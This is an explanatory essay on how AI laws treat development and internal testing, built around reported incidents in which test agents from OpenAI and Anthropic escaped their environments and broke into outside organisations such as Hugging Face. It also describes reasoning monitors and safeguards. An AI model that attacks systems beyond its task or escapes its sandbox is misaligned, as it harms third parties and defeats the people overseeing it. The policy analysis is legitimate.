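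Someone who believes that AI's harms come from use could instead argue that an agent that can reach live systems is already deployed, whatever its developer calls the exercise. The claim that harm comes from deployment would then be true largely by definition, and it would not support rules that begin at release. OpenAI would have deployed a model without knowing it, because it believed its agents had no internet access. Much of post-training would also count as deployment, including the training runs in May. Anthropic comes close to this argument when it says that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in. That is sensible security advice, but it doesn't make a test the same thing as deployment.

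### Safeguards before and after release

The models in OpenAI's test lacked the safeguards of its released products. In those products, software blocks requests for dangerous security tasks, and the model has standing instructions to stay within its task. OpenAI also offers a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI left these safeguards out of the test because it was trying to measure the most its models could do.

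After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. Running the model with the software and instructions from OpenAI's released products could cut these attempts more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but the difference is large. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did.

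The same model can therefore be more dangerous in a test than in a customer's hands. This applies to each run, though, and the total also depends on how many runs there are:

expected attempts = number of runs × chance of an attempt per run

If 1% of 50,000 test runs led to an attempted break-in, there would be 500 attempts. If the rate fell to 0.01% after release but customers ran 100 million tasks, there would be 10,000. These figures are invented, and they probably exaggerate the risk after release, because few customers ask an agent to solve an impossible hacking task.

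Testers can measure a model's full abilities while using software that reads its reasoning and alerts staff, although software that refuses dangerous requests would distort the results. OpenAI already used such monitoring on many training runs, but not on this test. The company estimates that the current version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

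OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. All these measures apply during development, which is when the problem occurred.

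### How the damage compares with harm in use

The known damage from these break-ins is small compared with the harm from people's use of AI. Nobody has reported an injury, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an estimate of the cost to the organisations affected. If we guess that ten organisations each spent $5 million on repairs and investigations, the total would be $50 million, less than 6% of the $893 million that Americans reported losing to AI-linked fraud in 2025. The fraud figure also leaves out harms that are hard to put a dollar value on, such as the harm to the women in the at least 1.8 million sexualised images that Grok posted in nine days.

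The attack could have been much worse if the agents had been trying to damage Hugging Face rather than pass a test. They were briefly able to change some of the company's private code, and many other companies get models and data from its platform. Forlini reports that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed, and that they ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. Schneier on Security compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from a laboratory.

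The comparison also covers only the cases that somebody found. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions, so they might never have learned of them if Anthropic hadn't searched its records.

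## Where laws draw the line between development and use

A few words in a law's definitions often determine when it starts to apply. A law that applies only once a product reaches customers would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, but a law on training or internal use might have.

| Law or bill | Key words | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
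| EU AI Act | "placing on the market" and "putting into service" | In force; the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August |
| California's SB 53 | "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally" | Law since September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California's | Law since December 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Would suspend state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models | Discussion draft from June 2026 |

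### The EU's definitions and exemptions

The EU AI Act works much like a product safety law, and most of its duties begin when a company supplies a system or model. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the original text in a database of AI laws, defines "placing on the market" as making a system or model available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a customer or "for own use in the Union".

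A company that builds a system for its own staff can come under the Act without selling anything. But a team in San Francisco that uses its company's agents there may be excluded by the words "in the Union".

The wording on own use also covers systems but not models. Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, partly closes this gap, though such notes guide courts without binding them. If a company builds its own model into a system that it sells or puts into service, the model counts as being on the market too. The recital exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product for outsiders and don't affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk (the most capable ones, whose dangers could spread widely) should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.

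The Act has two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system goes on the market or into service. According to the Act's recitals, the exemptions are meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

The Act's exemption for testing does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which it defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. This definition fits OpenAI's test badly, even though an agent attacked a real company, because OpenAI meant the test to stay inside a simulation. On this reading, a company that deliberately tests a system in the real world has more duties than one whose agents end up there by mistake.

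### California's rules on internal use

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report before deploying one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that the law also has separate rules for large developers' internal use of models. Their published safety frameworks must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must review their risk assessments before deciding to release a model or use it "extensively internally". Every quarter, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

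New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical rules. Illinois goes slightly further by naming development as a possible trigger for its law, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. But the commentary adds that the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still begin at deployment.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill on state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that for three years the bill would override state laws on developing models, but not those on using or deploying them.

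The draft would still regulate development. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The framework would cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

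According to Trahan's office, the draft would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks for AI-made content. It would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

Watermarking is hard to classify as development or use, because watermarks are useful when somebody looks at an image, but someone has to build them into the product first. A state law requiring chatbots to direct suicidal users to a crisis line would also be hard to classify, because a company could comply by adding a filter or by retraining its model. The word "specifically" suggests that this law would survive, but a developer could still argue in court that it regulates development.

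Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the draft would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. That is a serious drawback if Congress fails to update the federal rules, because states would have to wait up to three years to respond to a new danger in how companies build models. The argument for the draft is that a developer can't easily train one model to fit 50 different sets of rules. Differing state laws on use are less of a problem, because a company can often change its product in one state without changing the model.

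In July, Obernolte and his fellow Republican Scott Franklin introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. The bill would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Neither the bill nor the larger draft appears to have become law by early December.

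The White House has asked less of developers. Days before the draft came out, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Because the reviews are voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

### A break-in during a test and a harmful chatbot

Two cases illustrate these differences. In one, a model being tested breaks into an outside company's computers, as happened to Hugging Face. In the other, a 15-year-old hurts himself after a public chatbot encourages him to.

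| Law or bill | Break-in during a test | Released chatbot harms a teenager |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed. If the Act applies, the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks beforehand and report a serious incident "without undue delay" | The developer of such a model has the same duties, with no dispute about whether the model is on the market |
| SB 53 | A large developer must cover internal use in its framework and quarterly summaries. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days | The developer must publish a transparency report before release. One injury probably triggers no further duty |
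| Great American AI Act | A large developer must cover internal use and its response to safety incidents in its framework | The framework also applies to released models, but one injury is far below the threshold for catastrophe. State laws on use stay in force |

SB 53 covers the test more clearly than the EU Act does, because it explicitly mentions internal use. But OpenAI might not have to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because the law mostly defines a critical safety incident by death, injury or catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether that applies to OpenAI's agents is debatable.

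If the incident did count, the deadline would have made little difference. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and told the public the next day. The 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, and New York's 72-hour deadline on 23 July. Deadlines matter more when a company would rather not disclose an incident. Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

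The EU Act does more for the teenager than the American frontier laws do. Its definition of a serious incident includes one person's death or serious harm to one person's health, even if the system caused it only indirectly. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report such incidents, which applies to developers of models with systemic risk. A small companion app that runs on somebody else's model would not have this duty, although it has the closest contact with the user.

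A report to a regulator does not compensate the victim. The teenager's family would need to bring another legal claim, like those Character.AI settled, or one under the EU's product liability rules. Those rules may have a loophole for break-ins. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the researcher Gianmarco Gori says a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the company's will. Gori asks whether an AI company should be able to escape liability by saying it didn't want the accident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

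### The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission may soon have to decide whether the Act covers tests that harm outsiders. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent formal questions to more than 30 AI providers in August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The two companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

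Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission has only asked for information and is assessing the replies.

Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers these tests. The Commission's summary of the law, *Scope and objectives*, supports this view, stating that the Act does not cover research and development before a model's release. Yet the Commission told Soares that developers of advanced models have duties "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

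Both statements can be true of a model that eventually goes on sale. The developer has no duties if it abandons the model after training, but if it releases the model, it must have managed the risks from the beginning. Under this reading, a developer can't be sure which rules apply to a training run until it decides what to do with the model. The reading also doesn't clearly cover a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

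The Commission could base its case on the company's procedures instead of the research model. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other advanced models and have signed a code of practice that commits them to assessing risks throughout a model's life and reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the code applies only to models the Act already covers, so signing it does not settle the dispute.

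The attack also involved a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the attack under the Act, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. An attack carried out only by unreleased models would be a harder case for the Commission.

The Commission has already read the law broadly at least once. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. This is good evidence of how the Commission interprets the law, but the EU's courts could disagree.

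If the Commission wins, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with sales of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, equal to 600 days of the maximum daily fine in the Great American AI Act. The AI Office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, but this has no effect on a model that was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says a company can also claim it has shut down one model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators could require preventive measures, such as cutting off internet access until the company fixes its safety problems.

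### Three gaps over internal use

Even if the Commission establishes that the Act covers dangerous tests, regulators would still know little about how companies use models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compared the laws as of January 2026 and found three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that go out of date and too little information for regulators.

The most basic problem is deciding which activities a law covers. Suppose a company tests a new model by asking it to improve the code that will train the next one, and keeps the code if it is good. The test is then also useful work, and by next week the model may be doing it every day. No single event marks the change from exempt research to regulated deployment.

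The paper argues that the EU's exemption for scientific research is for systems such as models that scientists build to study safety, and should not cover AI that speeds up commercial model development. It also argues that most models in serious internal use would come under the Act, because a company has to build them into a larger system first. Andrš (2026) likewise warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. This reading seems better for models that already do routine work, but it doesn't cover the period before that work begins.

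California's law avoids the argument about what counts as research, but it doesn't define "extensively", so the threshold might be ten engineers who use a model all day, or it might be a thousand. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, clearly defines "deploy" as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Under that definition, its ban on deploying models that don't comply would never apply to a model used only internally.

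Assessments go out of date because a company can keep changing an internal model without issuing a new version. If small changes make a model 2% better at some dangerous task each week, it will be almost 30% better after the 13 weeks between quarterly summaries (1.02¹³ ≈ 1.29). California and the EU both require updates after important changes, but the company largely decides which changes are important, and it could truthfully describe each weekly change as minor.

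The lack of information makes the other two gaps harder to close. Customers, journalists and rivals can examine a released model but not an internal one, so a regulator with the power to demand documents may not know there is anything to ask for. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. The EU requires detailed reports on a model only when it goes on the market. Before that, regulators mostly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

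Incident reports depend on somebody noticing the incident, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins. Whistleblowers can help, and SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but whistleblowers would have to recognise the problem and risk their careers.

Laws could base duties on what a model does, whatever the company calls the activity. The paper suggests asking whether a company relies on the model's work, whether the model can access sensitive systems and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The last criterion would have covered OpenAI's test, although nobody was relying on the results for ordinary business. A limit on the total computing power a company spends on running a model would be easier to verify, but it could cover harmless models and exclude a dangerous one that runs only briefly.

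Other industries have rules that apply before the first sale. American drug companies must submit detailed plans to the regulator before they test a drug on people, and nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. Drug trials are a useful comparison because a trial can hurt someone even if the drug is never sold. They are less useful for deciding when AI rules should begin, because a drug trial has an obvious first patient, while an AI company runs thousands of tests and nearly all of them are harmless.

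### Reasons to regulate each stage

A rule on the use of AI applies directly to the act that hurts someone and doesn't burden people who only do research on models. This argument for regulating use is most convincing for harms that depend on what a particular employer or criminal does.

Rules on use are harder to enforce when many people use the same faulty model. If 10,000 employers use the same hiring model and it unfairly gives women lower scores, an inspector would have to find and correct each employer, while the developer could fix the model once. Rules on development can also take effect before anyone gets hurt, and they can be limited to the few companies that build the most capable models. But regulators have to use confidential technical information to judge risks, and a badly written rule could delay harmless research.

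A law can regulate both the development and the use of AI. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a tool that screens CVs has duties, and so does a bank that uses it. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring tools. As a result, job applicants have to wait for some of the Act's protections, while the Commission can already enforce duties against the developers of frontier models.

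The same amendment bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. But the safeguards a developer can rely on include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and adding filters to the finished product. The legal duty begins at release, but a developer that waits until then will have missed the chance to clean the data before training.
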